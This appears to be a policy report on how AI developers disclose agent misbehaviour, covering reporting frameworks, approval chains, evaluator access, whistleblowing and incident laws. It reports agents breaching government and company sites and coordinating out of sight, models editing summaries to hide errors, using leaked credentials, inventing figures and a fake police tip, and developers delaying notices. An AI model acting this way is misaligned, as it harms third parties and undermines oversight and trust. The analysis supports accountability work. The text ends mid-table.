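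This is the right lesson, though keeping the promise will take some effort. OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. Immediate notices on that scale will include false alarms. Some will go to organisations with no security team, like the hobbyists behind the German wiki, who may not understand what the developer is asking them to do. A developer can reduce the burden by stating in the first line of each notice whether the recipient needs to act.

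The government ran a rapid review separate from the parliamentary inquiry, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. They include mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time, with some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that the government had not released the full review when it announced its response, and that the length of the reporting period was still unclear.

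The review also criticised the government's handling of the notice. Services Australia took four days to investigate OpenAI's email and pass it to the Signals Directorate, and agencies are now to receive clearer instructions on escalating incidents. A reporting deadline for developers will achieve little if agencies are slow to act on the reports.

For now, the companies alone decide whether to publish such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome a mandatory scheme.

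### Anthropic's unnamed agencies

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified at the same hearing that Anthropic had looked for unauthorised activity on Australian government systems and found none. He said it would tell the Australian authorities about any misaligned activity "within a matter of days, or sooner". By then, Anthropic had known for about a week that one of its models had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and it had not yet told them.

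The breaches in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in July and September led it to search a wider range of transcripts for less serious cases, and it published the results on 9 October. In one case, a model that could not load a practice copy of a government form found the real form online and submitted it. A State Department spokesman said Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form and that the department had processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. In another case, a model practising tasks on web pages invented a sighting near the scene of an unsolved murder and submitted it as a tip through a police website. The site's spam filter caught the tip before any detective saw it.

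Once Anthropic began telling people, it moved quickly and in a sensible order. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on Wednesday 7 October and the State Department on Thursday. On Friday it gave the details to the Super Intelligence Force, the new White House unit overseeing AI, which responded by demanding immediate disclosure from all developers. Anthropic made its public disclosure the same day.

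However, Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September and did not tell the police until nine days later. That was late, even if it may count as "a matter of days", because the model had sent one message to one recipient and Anthropic had little to investigate before calling. If the spam filter had missed the tip, detectives could have spent those nine days looking for a witness who did not exist. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Most of that delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip.

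### Reasons to withhold a name

Anthropic said some of the cases involved federal, state and local agencies but did not name them. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the agencies asked not to be named, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Ghaffary attributes the request only to "some of the affected parties". If only some agencies asked, Anthropic withheld more names than it was asked to. This may be justified, because naming the rest would make the agencies that asked easier to guess.

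Two of the agencies did not stay anonymous for long. The Philadelphia police announced the false tip on the morning of 9 October, and the State Department confirmed the visa applications. Both were free to do this because a promise of anonymity binds the developer and exists for the victim's benefit.

Unfixed flaws are a strong reason for silence in some of these cases. Anthropic reported that its models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, and that one had obtained data from a state agency without paying the required fee. Anyone who knew which agencies were involved would know where to try the same thing. This reason hardly applies to the visa form or the tip line, where the model filled in a public form as any visitor could. The main reason for silence in those two cases was the agency's preference, and neither agency turned out to need silence.

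A victim's wishes still deserve some weight. The agency did not choose to take part in a test, and publicity may embarrass it and attract curious intruders. Developers also depend on victims for server logs, which an agency will share less willingly if it expects to be named publicly. But an agency may want to hide poor security, and a public body has a weaker claim to do that than a private company because the public pays for its systems and relies on them.

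When a developer does not name the affected agency, outsiders cannot check the developer's account. The visa applications show how much can depend on details that only the victim supplies. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and the last to May 2026. Hoefer writes that the model filed them "across May and August", which a reader would take to mean 2026. If PJ Media is right, the department waited more than 13 months to hear about most of them. If the August applications were filed in 2026, it waited just over two months at most. A reporter can settle the question by asking the State Department, but could not do so if the agency were unnamed.

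Anthropic's judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" is also hard to verify. The Philadelphia police partly supported it by confirming that the tip went to spam, but they also complained about the delay. The White House described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", which sounds much worse. For the unnamed agencies, readers have only these two descriptions, from a company with an interest in minimising the events and an administration with an interest in looking firm.

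A developer can reduce this drawback without naming anyone. It can disclose the kind of agency, the dates when the model acted and when the developer and the agency each learned of it, and whether the agency has fixed the flaw and agrees with the description. An outside reviewer with the kind of access to transcripts that METR had obtained at Anthropic could confirm the number of cases and the dates while keeping the names confidential.

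### What Transluce could compare

OpenAI had handled its American cases differently two weeks earlier. On 25 September it said its agents had interacted unexpectedly with several US government websites, and it named the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and the Census Bureau. It said the agents had accessed publicly available information and that it had found no sign of a compromise. According to Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, said the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

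The two findings are hard to reconcile. OpenAI described agents reading public data in odd ways, while Transluce described an unsuccessful attempt at an attack. The Insider, summarising a Bloomberg report, calls the attempt primitive. Perhaps OpenAI had not found the Education Department episode, or had found it and was still investigating. The agents may also have belonged to someone else, since Transluce said only that they appeared to come from OpenAI. Altman described the review as extensive and ongoing, so OpenAI was not claiming that its list was complete.

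Because OpenAI had named agencies, readers could see that Transluce's finding involved a different one, the Education Department. If OpenAI had written only that its agents had used "several federal websites", readers could have assumed that the department was among them. Anthropic's report lacks this detail, so anyone who later finds traces of Claude on a government site will struggle to tell whether the incident is new or already disclosed.

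### Whom to tell first, and when consent runs out

In these cases there was good reason to tell the affected party before the public. Only Services Australia could take its website offline, and if OpenAI had announced the breach first, it would have shown attackers a way in that still worked. The developer should send notice on the day it has good grounds to think that its model accessed the system, even if it cannot yet say what the model took. It should also telephone, and keep calling until a person with the authority to act confirms receipt. For a government system, the developer should notify the national cybersecurity agency at the same time, in case the affected agency doesn't read the notice.

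The developer tells the public after it tells the agency. Telling the agency first gives it time to press for silence, as McDonald planned to, so the first public notice should have a fixed date. The three days allowed in the freight company's case would be reasonable here too. The developer does not need the agency's permission to publish that its model gained unauthorised access to a government website and that the operator knows. The agency, like the freight company, may publish about its own systems at any time.

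A victim's consent should govern less than "mutual agreement" implies, and no victim, public or private, should be able to decide whether the public learns that an incident took place. An agency can fairly ask a developer to withhold the details of a flaw until it has repaired the flaw or taken the site offline, and to withhold the agency's name for as long as the name would help an attacker. A private company or an individual may have grounds to stay unnamed indefinitely, but a public body usually does not. Because a public body can often switch off a faulty website in an evening, as Services Australia did, repairs seldom justify months of anonymity.

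Waiting for consent therefore becomes concealment if the developer stays silent after the affected party has had time to protect itself, whether at the victim's request or for the developer's own convenience. In the Medicare case, that point came no later than the evening of 15 September, when the site went offline, and the silence lasted another nine days. OpenAI cannot explain the 29 days before its email by saying it was waiting for consent, because it did not tell Services Australia about the incident until 10 September.

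## OpenAI's reporting framework and who may approve publication

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out on 16 September 2026, eleven days after the company admitted that its practices had not kept up with events like the wiki incident. The framework is voluntary, and no other AI developer had published one like it. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI describing its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Staff had often waited to report several cases together, or had added them to a new model's system card.

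### From a flag to a report

Any OpenAI employee may flag a possible case of misalignment and ask the company to publish it. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still do not know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Senior people on those teams decide whether to tell the public. Disputes go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that also assesses whether new models are safe to release, and then to the company's leadership.

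Each case enters one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes.

| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those needing little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Those needing more technical review | Twelve business days |
| Large investigation | Complex cases, including those that may require notice to third parties or a wider safety review | None |

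OpenAI only "aims" to meet the two targets, and how strict they are depends on when the count starts. If it starts when an employee flags a case, staff have to choose a track quickly. If it starts only after they choose, they could discuss the case for a month and still publish it within six business days of choosing.

According to The AZB's *OpenAI to Regularly Report AI Misbehavior in New Transparency Push*, future reports will cover unauthorised actions, coordination between models, attempts to evade oversight, and failures that cast doubt on existing safety measures. The incidents can occur at any stage from training to public use. These categories are broad, and a case can qualify without harming anyone. But they set no threshold for how serious an unauthorised action must be before OpenAI will publish it.

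A report has to cover what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it will do next. OpenAI may publish before it has fully explained or fixed the problem. Every flagged case gets some review, however, so The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* goes too far in saying that OpenAI will publish even before investigating. Staff can report an event without stating its cause, and a similar option might have spared Anthropic from retracting its July explanation.

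### The first six reports

OpenAI published six reports with the framework. Two concern the summaries that models write for themselves to continue a long task. In one, an unreleased model added instructions to disregard its normal constraints, and OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries during training to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour.

Another model, looking for a company's earnings figures, searched for access keys that people had accidentally exposed online and used them without permission. When it still could not find the figures, it invented them. A model that had calculated an answer about the size of lakes uploaded its own file to the internet so it could cite it as a source. In one of the last two cases, agents used a software repository as a message board. In the other, agents told to use only local files shared them through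 a public hosting site.

The Indian Express dates the uploaded citation to October 2025 and the shared files to April 2026. OpenAI published all six reports on 16 September, so the public waited at least 320 days to hear about the first incident and at least 139 days to hear about the second. Both waits are far longer than Manifold's 70-day median. OpenAI said it had observed all six behaviours in the previous six months, which fits the October case only if staff noticed it long afterwards. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* wrongly says that OpenAI released the reports over those six months.

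Most of the six cases would have suited a system card. The case of the exposed keys is different because using somebody else's credentials is unauthorised access, which makes it a serious model incident. Whoever owned the keys needed to be told directly to replace them, and a public report months later is a poor substitute.

### The Hugging Face breach on the slowest track

The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone to the Large Investigation track. That track suits the full report, which took until 26 August. But OpenAI published its first statement the day after it connected its agents with the breach. The track would not have required that statement, so staff could have followed the framework and said nothing until August.

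On this track, duties to third parties may delay even the first notice. In July, OpenAI had such duties to Hugging Face and JFrog, but neither duty required it to postpone the whole statement. Hugging Face had already published its own notice, and OpenAI protected JFrog by leaving out the product's name. Before staff delay a first notice for a third party's sake, they should have to explain why leaving out a detail would not be enough.

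The framework might have made more difference in May. By about 26 May, an OpenAI team had noticed the agents' message board and their access to the internet. If somebody had flagged this that day and the case had taken the 12-day track, a report would have been due on 11 June, a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. The report alone would not have stopped them, but it would have had to include that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and had reached the internet. The leaders of the July response, who knew nothing about the message board, could have read it.

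The framework's first real test came two days after its publication, when an Australian minister's staff asked whether OpenAI would disclose the Medicare breach. The framework's targets were little help to them, because it set none for breaches that required notice to a government agency.

The simplest cases therefore have the shortest deadline, and the most serious have none. A complete account reasonably takes longer when more went wrong, but the first notice should come sooner in serious cases, because a serious breach does more harm each day that users don't know about it. OpenAI could correct this by setting a separate, short deadline for the first notice on every track.

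### Where the wiki incident would have gone

The wiki incident fits at least three of the framework's categories, since the agents acted without authorisation, coordinated with each other and discussed how to avoid human attention. OpenAI issued its statement on 5 September. If an employee had flagged the incident on Monday 22 June, when the main burst of messages stopped, a report would have been due on 30 June on the fastest track or 9 July on the 12-day track.

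The incident would probably not have taken either of those tracks, however. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* summarises a statement of 25 September in which OpenAI said it was notifying organisations if its models might have bypassed their security controls or made a service less available, or if misaligned behaviour had harmed their sites in other ways. OpenAI used the term "agent spam" for models posting material that somebody else may have to clean up, and gave the example of models using public wikis as message boards. By that standard, OpenAI should have contacted the people who ran DSEwiki. Because the case involved notice to a third party, staff could then have put it on the track with no deadline.

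It would be odd if the moderator's work deleting pages gave OpenAI longer to keep quiet. A short email to the moderator on 22 June would have met the duty to notify, and staff could then have treated the case as a minor investigation.

Reviewers could also have decided against publishing. OpenAI initially did not disclose the wiki incident, partly because the behaviour resembled cases it had already reported. If reviewers may still reject a case for that reason, OpenAI could follow the framework without publishing the incident. Reviewers should at least have to record the dates and the affected site in a public list.

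The framework removes one earlier obstacle, because employees can now flag misalignment without first deciding whether it is also a security matter. By 25 September OpenAI had attributed even the Hugging Face breach to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks."

### OpenAI chooses the cases

Outsiders have no part in choosing which reports OpenAI publishes. OpenAI described the six reports as an initial set and warned readers not to infer from them how often misalignment occurs. That warning is accurate, but it reflects the main criticism of the framework, that a company choosing its own examples can leave out worse ones. The six did not include the RubyGems attack, which OpenAI had acknowledged five days earlier.

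OpenAI replies that the industry has no standard for disclosing misalignment, and that it hopes the framework is "a first step toward creating such standards", as quoted in The Indian Express. It plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. This is a reasonable answer to somebody who expected a finished standard, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI could not publish how many cases employees had flagged and how many it had rejected, which requires no agreement with anyone.

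An outside evaluator could check the rejections without reading all of them. Suppose employees flag 200 cases in a year, and OpenAI publishes six and rejects 194. The evaluator draws 60 of the rejected cases at random and finds none that OpenAI should have published. If OpenAI had wrongly rejected eight or more cases, the chance of drawing none of them would be less than 5%. Readers could then be fairly confident that OpenAI had wrongly rejected no more than seven of the flagged cases, though the check would not cover incidents that nobody had flagged.

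### What the companies' other documents settle

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles incidents that it may have to report by law. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, four months before the misalignment framework had its first test in Australia. An AI Safety Incident Response Plan sets out how staff assess an incident's severity and whom they alert, while a separate plan covers cybersecurity. Staff may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, a colleague, a user, a regulator or the press. They investigate, consider whether any law requires a report, and decide whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable".

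OpenAI does not say in that document who makes this last decision, but it does say how the document can be changed. The Safety Advisory Group, the chief information security officer, the general counsel and several other officers may propose changes, which the legal department oversees. OpenAI publishes important changes within 30 days and presents them to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

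The head of Preparedness, whose team worked on catastrophic risks, is one of the officers who may propose changes. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry on an OECD website, reports that OpenAI disbanded this team in August. If that is right, OpenAI needs to say who took over the team's duties.

The Hugging Face breach could have come under both incident plans and the misalignment framework, with different staff in charge of each. Unless OpenAI states which one governs the public notice, each group may assume that another is writing it. The simplest rule would be to apply the earliest deadline and make the staff working to that deadline responsible for the notice.

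Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have also published frameworks for severe risks, but these deal mainly with decisions to train or release a model. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that it aimed to inform governments if a model posed a serious and unmitigated risk to the public. That would be a regulator report about what a model can do, and the public might never see it. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 allowed staff to report breaches anonymously to a designated officer, which may alert the company to an incident. Meta concentrated in its Frontier AI Framework on the risks it would accept before developing or releasing a model. None of these provisions sets a deadline for telling the public about an incident.

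### Who could hold the authority

Seven people or groups could plausibly control a statement.

| Who | What they know | What they stand to lose | How they could block it | How they could rush it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety lead | What the model did and how reliable the evidence is | Trust in their own safety work; time for research | Ask for one more analysis | Publish an untested explanation |
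| Security chief | Which systems the model entered and whether the flaw remains open | Their job, if their controls failed | Cite an unrepaired flaw | Announce that the incident is over too soon |
| Legal counsel | Reporting duties and likely claims | The company's position in court | Narrow the investigation or the wording | Send a thin text to meet a legal deadline |
| Communications staff | What reporters are asking | The company's reputation | Wait for a better day | Publish to get ahead of a news story |
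| Chief executive | Product plans, funding and political contacts | A launch, an investment or their own position | Leave the request unanswered | Announce it during negotiations |
| Board safety committee | What managers choose to tell it | Directors' reputations and possible liability | Put the decision off to its next meeting | Order a statement before staff have checked it |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever its access allows it to see | Future access and income | Withhold its agreement, if the company needs it | Publish before the victim knows |

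The technical lead is the best person to write down what happened, and OpenAI is right to begin with safety and alignment staff. But the wiki incident showed that these people are not always the best judges of who needs to know about an incident.

A victim who has not been warned and a flaw that is still open are both good reasons for a short delay. The security chief knows most about both, but may also be responsible for the failure. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (2026) that many day-to-day security decisions at OpenAI fall to its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. Employees told them that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. Requiring him to approve every notice would therefore add someone who may first have to learn what happened and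 has the most commercial reasons to wait.

Lawyers have legitimate reasons for caution, and they may be the only people who notice that a legal deadline has started. They should be able to correct an inaccurate admission or remove private information, but they do not need the power to block the notice to do so.

Communications staff can make a notice easier to understand, but they should not decide when it comes out, because the date that suits the company may be too late for users who need to change their passwords.

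A board committee meets too rarely to approve urgent statements and relies on managers for information, so it is better placed to review delays afterwards. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the Hugging Face breach after the company had published its first statement.

### Approval, veto and a default

If publication requires someone's approval, the incident stays secret until they act, but if that person has only a veto, the notice goes out unless they object. The difference matters most when the person is busy, on holiday or reluctant to put an objection in writing.

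Suppose five people must approve a notice, and each has a 90% chance of doing so in time. If their decisions are independent, the notice goes out on time in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases. If instead one person has a veto and uses it in 10% of cases, 90% of notices go out on time. Real approvers influence each other, so the gap may be smaller, but each additional approval adds another way for a notice to be delayed or blocked.

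A developer could publish by default whenever a model accessed or changed an outsider's system without permission. The technical lead would write a few sentences of established fact, and the developer would publish them three business days after an employee flags the case, unless the security chief records a reason for delay. The record would include the security chief's name and what has to happen before publication, and the delay would expire after another three business days. The board committee would see the record immediately. Once the incident is public, the developer would also publish the reason for the delay, without any detail that would still help an attacker.

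Only a few reasons should justify delaying the first notice. The developer may need more time to reach the victim, the police may ask for a short delay to protect an investigation, or even a bare notice may point attackers to an unfixed flaw. Uncertainty about the model's motive should not justify a delay, because the first notice doesn't have to mention the motive.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. If an employee had flagged it that day, the default would have required a notice by 17 August or a written reason for delay. The security chief could fairly have written that Services Australia had not yet been told, but anyone reading that reason would have asked why not, 24 days before OpenAI sent its email.

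Under this default, officers may give the same vague reason every time, so the board committee should compare reasons across cases and reject any that doesn't name a specific obstacle. Staff may also hesitate to flag an event if doing so starts the countdown to a public deadline. Letting any employee flag a case, as OpenAI does, reduces this problem because the countdown can start even if a manager stays silent.

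The first notice could also be wrong, especially if staff have identified the wrong model. This risk is a reason to keep the notice short and to correct any error just as prominently, but it seldom justifies publishing nothing.

### METR's right to publish from inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an AI evaluator, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval.

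Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two organisations agreed in advance, but it cannot block the report. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can object publicly without revealing the missing information. OpenAI had kept much more control over what the reviewers of the Hugging Face breach could publish.

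These terms also improve on METR's earlier arrangements. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR said it had asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions on which METR's assessment would depend. METR could not yet publish the answers, so readers had to trust its judgement of them.

The new terms emerged from difficult negotiations. NDTV carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about the limits on access.

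Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will have less freedom. The company plans three levels of access:

- At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level.
- At the middle level, an evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to deletions that it may dispute publicly.
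- At the highest level, which METR has, an evaluator gets employee-like access and similar publication rights.

An organisation that needs approval to publish cannot act as an independent check when a company stays silent about an incident, however strong its technical skills. The level should therefore appear beside the evaluator's name whenever the company cites its work.

Independence also depends on who chooses the evaluator. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The METR team works under binding agreements and doesn't share its material with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect.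 A bank can't choose its examiners or end their work when an agreement expires.

The privilege exception could put some of the most useful records beyond METR's reach if lawyers take charge of an incident investigation from the start. METR could still study transcripts and interview staff, but might not be able to establish when a particular manager learned of an incident. An evaluator's contract should guarantee access to the original logs and the dates of internal decisions, even if it excludes lawyers' advice about them.

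METR has the right to publish but no duty to issue urgent notices, and six people can't watch every system at Anthropic. Under a default like the one above, METR could receive a record of each delay and check the stated reason against the logs. If Anthropic kept extending a delay without good reason, METR could publish the fact that an incident had occurred, after making sure the victim knew.

### Staff who disclose without approval

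Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's internal disputes comes from employees who had no permission to talk. Reuters relied on four anonymous sources for its account of resistance to a wider investigation. Frenkel and colleagues reported that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had emailed senior executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The New York Times saw the messages, so this account is better supported than one based only on recollection.

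The September framework might not have helped those two employees, because they were warning about poor monitoring and the framework mainly deals with behaviour that somebody has already observed. Even an employee who flags an incident has only a right to ask for publication. OpenAI should give that employee a written decision with reasons and let them appeal to the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee.

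OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers AI safety concerns and retaliation, and encourages staff to report early even if they are unsure whether something is misconduct. Under the policy, contract workers should go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. This could delay a contractor's report of an odd transcript, because the employer may know nothing about the model and may fear losing OpenAI's business. OpenAI could let contractors skip this step if they see any sign that a model has accessed an outsider's system.

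California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The protection covers employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department may fall outside it. The act does not list journalists or victims among the recipients of protected reports.

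The EU's whistleblowing directive protects people who go public if they reported a breach to the authorities and received no appropriate response in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive applies to breaches of EU law, including the AI Act, so it would not cover every embarrassing incident.

An employee who warns a foreign victim may therefore risk punishment, because the California act does not list foreign victims among those whom staff may tell. A call from someone at OpenAI to Services Australia in August could have protected the website weeks earlier. Developers could remove the risk by promising not to punish anyone who raises the matter internally, gets no action within a day, and then gives an affected party the facts it needs to protect itself. The promise should cover contractors, but it need not cover posting customer records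 or instructions for exploiting an open flaw, because a victim can protect itself without either becoming public.

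## Reporting duties in law and official guidance

OpenAI wrote its misalignment framework and can rewrite it, but legislators also impose reporting duties on developers. Few of those duties involve telling the public. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, reported in September that no broad US law required AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour unless it had already caused concrete harm. A company may have no clear duty to publish anything about alarming behaviour it discovers in a test if the behaviour exposes no personal data, hurts no consumer and makes no difference to investors.

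Data breach laws fill part of the gap. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, but the duty usually falls on whoever held the data. If the July breach had exposed such information, Hugging Face would have had to notify the people affected, even though OpenAI's agents broke in.

California, New York and the European Union have written incident-reporting rules specifically for developers of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act requires these developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines in days for those reports. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025. Meta declined, so only the Act's general duty applies to it.

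| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | Essentially the same | A "serious incident", which under the code includes a serious cybersecurity breach |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Learning of the incident, or determining that it occurred | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
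| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; reportedly 24 hours for an imminent risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
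| Does the report become public? | No; anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Not automatically; annual reports from 2028 | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The 72-hour limit is one of New York's main departures from California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. New York's 24-hour limit is less certain because it comes from a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and a developer should check it against the statute before relying on it.

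For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum penalty would be €600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million in California. The California figure is about what OpenAI told Australian legislators it was spending every two days to search its records for incidents. Only California's attorney general can seek the state's penalty, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer of an equally powerful model has the same duty to report, but the act provides no civil penalty if it fails to.

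### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or copies them without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
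- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share value does not count towards the $1 billion.

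This list leaves out a lot. If an agent escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of other companies' property but injured nobody, its developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the last item describes. In the first section's example, a purchasing agent cancelled several hundred real orders from a medical distributor. That incident would have to be reported only if a patient was physically harmed, and the developer might not learn of the harm for months, if ever.

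New York's definition is nearly identical to California's. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* sets out the same clause on deceptive models, and the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the two states define catastrophic risk in the same way. Illinois has passed a law with a 72-hour deadline that also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that it uses essentially the same definition. The three states therefore differ mainly in their deadlines for reporting this kind of event, which has probably never happened.

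The EU casts a wider net. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. There is no minimum number of victims. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. Its deadlines vary with the harm:

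- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A developer has twice as long to report a death as it does to report a computer intrusion, probably because an intrusion can spread during a delay and because it often takes longer to work out whether a model contributed to a death.

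### Discovery, determination and suspicion

California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", but the act does not define discovery. A developer could read this to mean that the period starts only once it concludes that the event meets the definition, so time spent on legal review would not count. A stricter reading would start the period when staff discover the facts, even if they have not yet classified the event. A court may eventually have to decide which reading is correct.

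New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents has had two starting points. Under the bill that legislators passed in 2025, the clock started when a developer learned of an incident or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. In her announcement that December, Governor Kathy Hochul instead described it as starting when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. A company can have grounds for a reasonable belief weeks before it determines anything, so a cautious developer would count from the earlier date. The new office that will oversee the act has the power to make rules and could settle which starting point applies.

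The European code deals with the problem best. Its deadlines apply if a signatory establishes that its model led to the harm or suspects this "with reasonable likelihood", so a company cannot extend the deadline by declining to confirm what it suspects. In the medical distributor's case, the developer confirmed on 10 March that the cancelled orders were real. If it then had good reason to suspect serious harm to a patient's health, its report to the AI Office would be due 15 days later, on 25 March. In California, the 15-day period would not begin until the developer discovered an injury.

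However, the code does not specify whose suspicion counts. At OpenAI in early July, some staff knew about the agents' message board when the leaders of the response did not. If any employee's suspicion counts, companies have a reason to make sure such observations reach the people in charge quickly.

### First reports and later updates

The European rules don't require developers to explain an incident within a few days, which developers often say they cannot do. Under the code, a signatory can leave the root cause until later. The first report gives the incident's start and end dates or the best available estimates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any recommendations for the authorities.

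Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must update the authorities at least every four weeks. It must file a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved, including the root cause and any related pattern in its monitoring data, such as earlier near misses. Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems in a separate part of the Act, likewise lets a provider file an incomplete first report and complete it later.

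Under the code, developers disclose incidents to a regulator in stages. Anthropic could have filed a complete first report without its account of Claude's beliefs, which it withdrew 41 days after publishing it.

California's form is shorter. A developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company could write that in an afternoon, so the 15-day deadline seems generous. But the follow-up rule is weak. A developer that learns more after filing "may" submit an amended report, and if it doesn't, the office may have only the first version.

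### The two cases under these rules

For the dates below, the reporting period for the Hugging Face breach starts on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. The period for the wiki incident starts on 21 June, when somebody on OpenAI's network opened DSEwiki.

| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Report due, if the rule applies | Wiki incident | Report due, if the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
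| California, 15 days | Arguable but unlikely | 4 August | Very unlikely | 6 July |
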